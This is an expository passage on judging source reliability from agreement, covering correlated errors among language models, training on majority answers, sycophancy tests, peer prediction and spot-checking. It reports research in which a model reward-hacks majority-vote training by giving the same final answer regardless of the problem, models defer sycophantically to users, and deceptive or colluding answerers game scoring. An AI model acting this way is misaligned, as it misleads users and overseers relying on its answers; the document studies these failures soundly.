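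Sources can share mistakes without copying, for instance when a question is misleading or when two programs use similar rules to extract facts from text. Li and colleagues describe a method that allows for such correlations between sources, including negative ones between sources that cover different subjects. Sometimes there is direct evidence of copying. On Twitter, for example, researchers can see who follows and retweets whom, so they don't have to infer all copying from shared mistakes.

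### Experts who agree because they follow one another

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered the same problem for a layperson choosing between experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He argues that the number of experts who hold a view matters only if they are at least partly independent. His extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once the layperson knows the guru's opinion, learning that a follower shares it adds no evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong.

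A second expert's agreement is evidence only if it was more likely if the first expert was right than if he was wrong. Suppose the layperson thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an expert with a reliability of 0.8 supports it. She should then be 80% sure. If a second, equally reliable expert examines the question independently and agrees, she should be 94% sure. If the second expert examines only half of such questions and repeats the first expert's answer on the rest, his agreement should raise her belief to only 86%. If he always repeats the first expert's answer, her belief should stay at 80%.

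David Coady replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that agreement between dependent experts can still be evidence. A follower may know nothing about the claim but be good at choosing whom to follow. The layperson can then learn something about the expert from the follower's agreement.

Suppose the layperson thinks an expert is equally likely to be good, with a reliability of 0.9, or to be guessing. When he supports a claim that she had thought equally likely to be true or false, she becomes 70% sure of it. She then learns that someone has chosen to follow him, and that this person follows 80% of good experts but only 40% of guessers. The odds that the expert is good double, and her belief in the claim rises to 77%. If three such people had each decided separately to follow him, her belief would rise to 86%.

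Coady's reply therefore holds, but however many followers there are, they can't raise her belief above 90%, the reliability of a good expert. Three independent experts of that reliability would raise it to 99.9%. Later followers also add little if they joined because the expert already had a following, rather than choosing independently. Coady offers only a qualified defence of counting experts and accepts that it is often a bad idea.

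### A biased reader who hears every side

Sources can also share an error with the person who judges them. The newspaper reader with an accuracy of 0.2 and an unnoticed conservative bias of 0.15 overrated a single like-minded outlet. Gentzkow and colleagues ask what happens if she reads many outlets on every issue, including neutral and liberal ones.

Suppose one outlet always reports the exact truth $\omega$. Another has an accuracy of 0.6 and a bias of 0.8 towards the conservative position $v$, with no random error, so it reports $0.6\,\omega + 0.8\,v$. By comparing their reports, she can separate $\omega$ from $v$ completely. However, the reports don't tell her which of these, or which mixture of them, is the truth. She relies on her own reading for that, so she looks for the mixture that predicts it best. This is $0.2\,\omega + 0.15\,v$, and rescaling it to a variance of 1 gives

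$$\frac{a\,\omega + b\,v}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} = \frac{0.2\,\omega + 0.15\,v}{0.25} = 0.8\,\omega + 0.6\,v.$$

Her beliefs therefore correlate at 0.8 with the truth and at 0.6 with the conservative position. She forms them by giving the slanted outlet a weight of 0.75 and the perfect one 0.35. Her error variance is 0.40, although she believes it is zero.

This result requires at least two outlets that differ in bias and report only truth and slant. Gentzkow and colleagues show that a large number of outlets with random errors can also produce it, because the errors average out. The reader must see enough issues to learn all the correlations, and she must know which position is conservative. The result also assumes that she puts her own accuracy at 0.25, the lowest figure that fits what she sees. With a higher figure, her beliefs would be weaker but would contain truth and slant in the same proportions.

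Reading more outlets can help or hurt her, depending on which one she would otherwise have read alone. Suppose three outlets have no random error, and one is neutral while the other two have equal and opposite biases. The table shows what happens if she reads only the outlet she trusts most. Disagreement is between her and a reader with the opposite bias who does the same, on the scale where 1 means perfectly opposite beliefs.

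| Bias of the partisan outlets | Outlet she trusts most | Disagreement | Her error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Like-minded | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | Like-minded | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 0.98 | Neutral | 0 | 0.04 |

If both readers read all three outlets, disagreement is 0.36 and her error variance is 0.40 in every row. Reading all three therefore helps when the partisan outlets have a bias of 0.8, because her favourite outlet is then more slanted than she is. It hurts when their bias is 0.5, because her favourite is then less slanted than she is. It also hurts when their bias is 0.98, because they are so slanted that she would otherwise choose the neutral outlet, while reading all three lets her reconstruct her own mixture of truth and slant. For this reader, more outlets reduce disagreement when the partisan outlets' bias is between 0.6 and 0.96.

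When the outlets have random errors, reading all of them can also make her more overconfident, because together they predict her own reading better than any one of them does. Under some further assumptions, this makes her trust differ less between outlets.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

People who combine answers from several language models often hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two sets of multiple-choice answers with known solutions. One set came from a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other from Stanford's Helm leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

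When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Every pair on that leaderboard exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

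Models shared more errors if they had the same developer or the same architecture. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised the rate of shared errors by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. The regression for Helm predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure rises to about 74%.

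Choosing better models doesn't make their remaining errors more independent, which is a problem for anyone who estimates reliability from agreement. Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared error. A question with one especially tempting wrong option will also lead models to the same error, but that is a real shared error for an estimator without the key. The measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same questions, so it covers only part of the dependence between them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

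Shared errors can also spread when models talk to one another. *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how individual messages affect the model that receives them. It compared the receiver's original answer with its answer after one message was removed or scrambled and everything else was kept the same. For the small model Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages turned a wrong answer into a right one and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one, so messages improved its accuracy on average. For another small model, Gemma-3-4B, messages reduced accuracy on average.

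The researchers also compared debate between agents with simpler methods. In one test, models chose between two candidate answers to each of 200 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.7 | 59.2 |
| Vote among six answers from one agent | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Debate between agents | 52.8 | 59.8 |
| Selected messages | 68.8 | 65.8 |

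Debate did about as well as a vote among one agent's own answers for Gemma-3-4B, and slightly worse for Qwen3-8B. If the agents had brought independent evidence, debate should have had a clearer advantage. The last row shows the method that Meng and colleagues propose, a small program that decides which messages the receiver should see, partly from how they change the receiver's internal activity. It did best on this test, but it had been trained on 340 tasks with known answers from another dataset, so it did not learn to recognise good messages from agreement alone.

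These figures show that messages can introduce errors, but not how often the sender and receiver already shared the same error. The researchers planted shared errors only in a separate, artificial task, where messages supporting the error pushed the receiver further towards it.

### Training on the majority answer

Researchers can also treat a language model's repeated answers to a question as if they came from separate sources, and take the most common answer as the truth. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without access to the correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times, and training rewarded every answer that matched the most common one.

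At first this worked well. On competition problems the model had not trained on, its accuracy roughly doubled at the peak. When the training problems came from either of two easier collections, it did about as well as a model trained with correct answers. When they came from a harder collection, DAPO, it reached 75% of such a model's final performance.

But after about 400 to 600 training steps on DAPO, accuracy collapsed while the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model trained the same way. Asked how much sugar a solution required, the model correctly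 calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received full reward.

The early success needs explaining too, since a vote can't correct the answer to a question the model usually gets wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that this success depends on how errors on different questions are related. Each training update combines the effects of all the questions in a batch. If the majority is wrong on different questions for unrelated reasons, the effects of these errors point in different directions and mostly cancel out. The effects of correct answers have more in common, so they add up.

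Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models. At the start of training, training on majority answers changed each model in the same direction as training on correct answers would have, within the margin of error. In one model's first batch of 256 questions, the majority was wrong on 76 of the questions they analysed. Training on the batch still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of these, because the other questions outweighed the wrong label.

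They also corrupted the correct labels on purpose. Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction of the change the same, but flipping the same share by a consistent rule, targeting the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, made the direction badly wrong. As with the sensors near the pipe, a modest error that many reports share does more harm than a larger one that varies between reports.

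This explains why training on majority answers can start well, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep going well. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, the model trained on correct answers still finished ahead. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majorities are wrong more often on hard questions. Rewarding a wrong majority makes it larger the next time. In a small experiment on reading charts, *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) found that where the majority was already wrong, training made the model hold to its wrong answer more firmly, though the size of the effect varied.

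Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the collapse. One was to keep the original model's majority answers fixed, so that the model could not earn more reward by changing the majority. This made training much more stable, with about the same performance. Another was to train only on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most, which delayed the collapse and let the model keep improving. Neither method needs correct answers, but neither can correct a mistake that the original model makes consistently. The third method was to check the model's accuracy during training on a small set of problems with known answers and stop when it peaked. About 170 problems, or 1% of the DAPO collection, were enough.

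## Ways to add information that agreement lacks

Shafayat and colleagues needed only about 170 known answers to stop training before their model collapsed. Known answers provide information that agreement can't, but they are often the hardest to get. Someone estimating precision can try several easier measures first.

### Asking before telling

The easiest way is to collect a source's report before revealing one's own belief. If a technician hasn't heard what an engineer's gauge showed, he can't shift his report towards it, so the engineer can average the two readings and reach an error variance of 0.5. If he has picked up even a vague hint of her reading, the lowest error variance she can reach is 0.6, because she can't fully remove the hint's effect.

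The wording of a question can also reveal a belief. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) cites experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which language models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more so when users spoke in the first person. It is therefore better to ask "Is the tank too hot?" than "I think the tank is too hot, don't you?"

The precision estimate also depends on which of a source's answers the estimator counts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so more often. When the objection named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions gave up firmly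 held answers as often as loosely held ones. A retraction under pressure is therefore weak evidence of how sure the model was, and the first answer is the one to record.

The same precaution applies between sources. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* mentions findings that crowds become less accurate when their members can communicate, presumably because their errors become correlated.

If the listener asks for the source's report before stating her own view, the source can't defer to that statement. This doesn't remove a bias they already share, and the source may still defer to views it knows from earlier conversations. The main drawback is that an adviser who doesn't know her reasoning can't point out a flaw in it. She can avoid most of this drawback by recording the first report and then discussing her own view, as long as she doesn't count the discussion as a second independent report.

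### Varying the stated belief at random

If a source expects to hear the listener's view, she can measure how much it defers. Suppose the engineer tosses a coin each day and tells the technician a figure one degree above or one degree below what her gauge really shows. As before, his report gives the figure he hears a share $L$:

$$r = (1-L)\,s + L\,(x + z),$$

where $s$ is his own reading, $x$ is hers, and $z$ is +1 or −1 depending on the coin. The coin has nothing to do with the temperature or with either gauge's errors. If his reports are higher on average after +1 than after −1, the only explanation is that he is following her. The difference between the two averages is $2L$, so a difference of 0.6 means that $L$ is 0.3. She can then recover his own reading from each report:

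$$s = \frac{r - 0.3\,(x+z)}{0.7}.$$

The average squared gap between the recovered readings and her own is 2. She subtracts her gauge's variance of 1 and correctly estimates his as 1. Without the test, deference this strong would have led her to an impossible negative estimate of his variance, with no sign of the cause.

Estimating $L$ takes a lot of data. If she measures each report relative to her true reading, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1 after 100 days and 0.05 after 400. An error of 0.1 matters because she would estimate the technician's variance as 0.55 with $L$ at 0.2 and as 1.75 with $L$ at 0.4.

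The test needs no ground truth, but it can't detect a source that sincerely shares the listener's bias. The like-minded newspaper prints the same story whatever the reader says, so its share is zero, yet she still overrates it. The test also misses deference to anything the listener doesn't vary, such as the engineer's past opinions that the technician remembers. The engineer also has to repeat the test many times and mislead a colleague. Both problems are smaller with a chatbot, since she can ask the same question in separate conversations and state opposite beliefs.

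*THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy in language models as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. A model that would have given the same answer anyway is merely agreeing. *BASIL* (2025) adds that a stated belief can be evidence, so a rational adviser may move towards it. To separate this rational updating from sycophancy, it measures how much further the answer shifts when the belief is attributed to the user rather than to a third party. This control helps in judging whether a model is behaving badly, but a listener who only wants to combine the answer with her own reading should subtract the whole shift. Even a rational adviser's answer already includes her opinion, and she would otherwise count it twice.

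### Measuring deference in language models

Bhalla and Gligorić applied the test to six language models and three kinds of question with no agreed answer. They drew 500 examples of each kind and added a sentence that leaned towards or away from one answer, in twelve wordings that ranged from "maybe" to "certainly". The models had to reply with a single word or letter. If $P_+$ is how often a model gives the chosen answer when the user leans towards it, and $P_-$ is how often it does so when the user leans away, the score is

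$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P_+ + \tau}{P_- + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the user's opinion makes no difference, and 0.3 means that the model gives the answer twice as often when the user favours it.

| Question | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Was the writer at fault in a quarrel? | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 |
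| Which of two answers is better? | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 |
| A contested yes-or-no question | Gemma 3 4B, 0.66 | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 |

More confident statements generally moved the models further, and instructions to "consider" that something was certainly true had the strongest effect. Claude Haiku's negative score means it leaned slightly away from the user on contested questions.

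The score $S$ can show that deference exists, but it doesn't measure the share $L$ that a listener needs to subtract. Suppose a model repeats the user's opinion on 30% of questions and answers the rest independently. Then $P_+ - P_-$ is 0.3 whatever the model's own opinions are, but $S$ is 0.27 if the model would choose the answer half the time on its own and 0.72 if it would choose it a tenth of the time.

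The tiny $\tau$ also inflates some scores. With one wording, Mistral's score reached 5.97, which is possible only if Mistral almost never chose the first answer after the user had ruled it out. With a $\tau$ of 0.01, the score would have been about 2. If all twelve wordings count equally, this one accounts for about 0.5 of Mistral's average of 1.35.

Bhalla and Gligorić also tried to reduce the deference. Telling models not to be sycophantic didn't work reliably and made Llama 4 Scout worse. It worked better to ask them to work out what they would have said if the user had suggested the opposite. On contested questions with confident users, this reduced Claude Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02, but pushed Claude Haiku's to −0.37. Claude Sonnet, the only model they tested for this, still responded to real evidence. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the study can't show whether the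 models' answers became more accurate.

### Paying people for predictable reports

Another approach uses what one source's report implies about the others'. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed *peer prediction* to reward honest reviews when nobody will ever verify them (*Eliciting Informative Feedback*, 2004; published in a journal in 2005).

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A buyer who has a bad experience should think the product is probably bad but still give the next buyer a 54% chance of a good experience. If a website pays her for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by falsely reporting a good experience.

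Peer prediction treats a buyer's review as a forecast of the next buyer's review. The website assigns a 71% chance that the next buyer will report a good experience if she reports a good one, and a 54% chance if she reports a bad one. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave the next buyer's actual report. After a bad experience, her expected score is −0.69 if she is honest and about −0.75 if she lies. The website can add a constant so that reviewers don't lose money, and multiply the payments to encourage effort.

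Honesty is a reviewer's best choice only if the next reviewer is honest. If all the reviewers claim a good experience every time, each scores −0.34, and anyone who reports a bad one scores −0.62. Honest reviewers average −0.63. So the reviewers can settle on reviews that contain no information and score higher than they would by telling the truth.

Later *multi-task* methods fix this by rewarding reviewers for how much more often they agree about the same product than about different products. Honest reviewers in the example agree 62.5% of the time about the same product and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn 0.08. Reviewers who always say "good" agree equally often in both cases and earn nothing. However, reviewers who collude can still earn more than honest ones. If half the products come in blue boxes and reviewers praise only those, they always agree about the same product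 and agree half the time about different ones, so they earn 0.5. They agree because of the box color rather than the product's quality, just as the websites agreed because they relied on the same clerk.

Peer prediction also requires the website to know the reviewers' error rates, the 85% and 45%, in advance. It can give reviewers a reason to report what they experienced, but an estimator can't use it to learn how accurate the reviewers are.

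The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't need those figures. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. An answer $k$ earns

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share choosing } k}{\text{average predicted share choosing } k},$$

and respondents earn a separate score for accurate predictions. Someone who holds an opinion usually takes it as a sign that others hold it too, so she expects it to be more common than other people predict. Her honest answer therefore has the best expected score, provided that the others are honest, that everyone starts from the same background beliefs, and that there are many respondents.

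Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a version of the Bayesian Truth Serum for small groups in 2012. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the original in several studies, mostly by asking people what they recognised. *Collective Revelation* proposes a mechanism that also adjusts for how well informed each expert is, which is closer to estimating precision.

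### Answers that are more popular than expected

Asking people to predict how others will answer can also correct a majority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. If 65% of people say "yes" but the group predicted on average that 75% would, "no" is more popular than expected, so the rule picks "no".

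To see why this can work, suppose respondents all know that 90% of them would say "yes" if the answer were yes, and 65% would if it were no. The majority says "yes" in both cases, so an observer who doesn't know these figures can't settle the question from the vote alone. Respondents start out thinking yes is 44% likely, and each has one piece of private evidence. Those whose evidence favours yes become 52% sure of it and predict that 78% will say "yes". The others become 82% sure of no and predict that 70% will say "yes". If the answer is no, 65% say "yes", which is below the average prediction of 75%.

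Every prediction lies between 65% and 90% because nobody is certain which case is real. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so comparing it with the predictions shows which end. The only figures the organiser needs are the votes and predictions.

Asking people how confident they are would not be enough to identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say "yes" with 67% confidence and one-third say "no" with 83% confidence. The right answer is no for the first question and yes for the second. The responses differ only in people's predictions of how others will answer. The group expects 81% to say "yes" to the first question and 42% to the second.

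Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. On general knowledge, the rule made only 14% fewer errors. Respondents mostly predicted fairly even splits on those questions, which left less room for the rule to overturn the majority.

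The artworks show how the rule can correct a shared error. People know that expensive art is rare, so they hesitate to call a given piece expensive. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time, because the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

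The rule can't recover an answer that no respondent knows. If every respondent believes the same mistaken clerk, they will all vote and predict alike. The rule also depends on how accurately respondents predict the vote. If 20% of people believe that the Moon landings were fake and the group expects only 10% to believe it, the rule picks the conspiracy theory. Respondents can also manipulate the rule by predicting a low vote for the answer they want to win.

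The rule requires asking each person one more question, and it needs a fairly large group. With 100 people, the 10-point gap between 65% and 75% is about two standard errors, but with 30 it is only slightly more than one. An estimator can score individual sources against the answers the rule picks, but the rule's mistakes will carry over into the scores.

### Peer prediction with language models

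*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the surprisingly popular rule to combine language models' answers. It uses the other models' answers to calculate how likely each model is to give a particular answer, instead of asking the models for predictions.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to judge long written answers. A small model, which they call the expert, estimates how probable one model's answer $A_t$ is, first alone and then after reading another model's answer $A_s$. The second model earns

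$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t).$$

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what others wrote. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can help predict other people's answers, including their mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without using correct answers, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. But peer prediction takes more computation. One evaluation on about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a model acting as judge.

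The method needs enough honest participants. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A much smaller expert was more resistant to deception, but its results were mixed when three participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the pool is large and diverse enough, honesty is approximately the best strategy even when participants start from different beliefs. The proof covers one participant who lies alone, but not several who collude.

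The choice of expert can also reverse the results. In one test, the correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice even this method benefits from some ground truth.

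### Doubting one's own reading

An estimator can also change her assumptions. The newspaper reader overrated the like-minded outlet because she was certain that she had no bias. Suppose she knows her accuracy but allows that she may have a bias of up to 0.15 in either direction, and that an outlet may have any bias consistent with its accuracy. The same correlations then give her a range for each outlet instead of a single figure.

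| Her accuracy | Like-minded outlet (true accuracy 0.3) | Neutral outlet (true accuracy 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.05 to 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 to 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.91 |

With an accuracy of 0.6, she can tell that the neutral outlet is probably better, but with 0.2 she learns almost nothing about either outlet. The ranges include the truth and would stop her from confidently choosing the wrong outlet, but admitting to a possible bias doesn't tell her which way she leans.

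The engineer can also cap the precision she assigns to any source. She can base the cap on the size of a hidden bias she can't rule out. If she thinks a source could easily be 0.7 degrees too high or too low, the variance of that possible bias is about 0.5, so she shouldn't assign any source a precision above 2. For the technician who took a fifth of his report from her reading, the cap reduces the weight she gives him from 78% to 67%. Her actual error variance falls slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50, and her estimate of it rises from 0.22 to 0.33, so she is less overconfident.

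The cap makes the combined estimate less precise when a source really is excellent. If she applied it to a laboratory thermometer with an error variance of 0.01, her combined estimate would have a variance of 0.12, about twelve times what it would be with the correct weight. A cap therefore makes most sense for sources whose apparent precision comes only from agreement.

A third precaution is to repeat the calculation with the same fixed trust for every source. After the honest witness's five denials, the juror's belief was 92% with updated trust and 22% with fixed trust. A gap that large is a sign that her conclusion depends mainly on how she judged the witness. She still can't tell which figure to believe, because neither method was always more accurate in the simulations by Hahn and colleagues.

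If the two calculations agree, she has one less reason to worry, but they can both be wrong. When the three websites relied on one clerk, even a reader with a fixed trust of 0.66 would be 88% sure, when the true figure was 70%.

### What a few checks buy

When these measures leave an important question open, the estimator needs some known answers. If a source is right 80% of the time and she checks 50 of its answers, the standard error of its measured reliability is

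$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.06.$$

She can be fairly confident that the source's reliability is between about 0.69 and 0.91. That range is too wide to rank it against a source that is right 75% of the time, but it easily rules out guessing. Halving the error would take 200 checks in total.

For numerical reports, a handful of checks against an accurate reference can reveal a bias that unlimited comparisons between instruments would miss. If a sensor's random errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error over 16 checks has a standard error of $\sigma/4$, so a bias of $\sigma/2$ is two standard errors from zero. Sixteen checks could still miss that bias by chance. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level requires about 32 checks, and larger biases require fewer. A single comparison with an accurate thermometer would have cast doubt on the calibration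 that made all three instruments read two degrees too high.

Checks are especially useful when agreement has already narrowed the possibilities. In the three-source example, the best source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. Each check that finds it right multiplies the odds in favor of 90% by nine, so three correct answers in a row multiply them by 729. The four-source test left two explanations for which pair shared errors, and about 50 checks of sources 1 and 4 would separate them by two standard errors.

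Checking a source against the truth also takes far fewer observations than comparing it with a poor reading. The newspaper reader with an accuracy of 0.2 needed 10,000 issues to estimate the better outlet's accuracy with a standard error of 0.05. If she could learn the truth about 50 issues, she would get the same standard error by comparing the outlet's reports with the facts. Her own bias would no longer matter, because the comparison would not use her judgements.

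To find the truth, an engineer may have to shut down the tank, and a reader may have to wait years for an inquiry to report. Some questions, such as which moral view is right, may have no answer that everyone would accept as a check.

### Whether checked questions resemble the others

Fifty checks measure a source's reliability only on questions like the ones checked. Checked questions are often easier, because facts that are simple to verify are also simple to report correctly. Suppose a source is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If 80% of the checked questions are easy but only 20% of the unchecked ones are, the source will be right on 88% of the checked questions and 67% of the unchecked ones.

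The estimator can correct for differences between checked and unchecked questions if she can sort them all by difficulty, for example by how much her sources disagree about them. She then measures reliability separately on the easy and hard checked questions and weights the results by the shares of easy and hard questions among the unchecked ones. This works only if difficulty is the reason the source's reliability differs between the checked and unchecked questions. It won't help if the source is careful about physics but partisan about politics.

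Some evidence suggests that results don't transfer between subjects. Qiu and colleagues compared their peer-prediction scores with known accuracy in many fields. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.66 across science and technical subjects, but 0.33 in other subjects, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Someone who tested the method on mathematics and then relied on it for general knowledge would have tended to prefer the less accurate answers. This evidence is only indirect, because the figures concern a method of scoring sources, not the reliability of a single source.

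Deference also varies with the question. In Bhalla and Gligorić's study, Mistral scored much higher when comparing answers than when judging quarrels. A model that seems independent on one kind of question might follow its users closely on another. The estimator can measure deference without ground truth, so she can run the randomised-belief test on both the checkable and the uncheckable questions. If the shares differ a lot, she has reason to doubt that the source's record on the checkable questions carries over to the uncheckable ones. If they match, its deference carries over, but its other errors may not.

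A source that knows which answers the estimator will check can also be careful with only those. The risk of exposure could keep the ordinary news outlet honest only because the outlet couldn't tell which stories would be exposed. If it could tell, it would report those honestly and slant the rest, and its checked record would look excellent. The estimator should therefore choose at random which answers to check, after the source has reported. The checked questions will then be representative of all those she could check, but they may still differ from questions that nobody can check.

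### A decision procedure

1. Write down your own reading, then collect each source's first report without revealing yours or letting the sources hear one another.
2. If a source may already know your view, vary what you tell it at random. Subtract the share it takes from you before estimating its precision.
3. With at least three sources and many questions, estimate their reliabilities from how often they agree, and test for shared errors if there are four or more. With a single question and a large group, ask people to predict one another's answers as well.
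4. Recalculate with a cap on precision, and again with the same fixed trust for every source. If all the versions lead to the same decision and a shared error is unlikely or would do little harm, act on it.
5. Otherwise, check a random sample of answers to questions that resemble the one you care about. Three or so may settle whether the sources are usually right or usually wrong. Fifty give a rough measure of one source's reliability.
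6. If you can't check any similar question, keep the cap, work out the conclusion for the whole range of reliabilities that fit the evidence, and prefer a decision that would be acceptable anywhere in that range.
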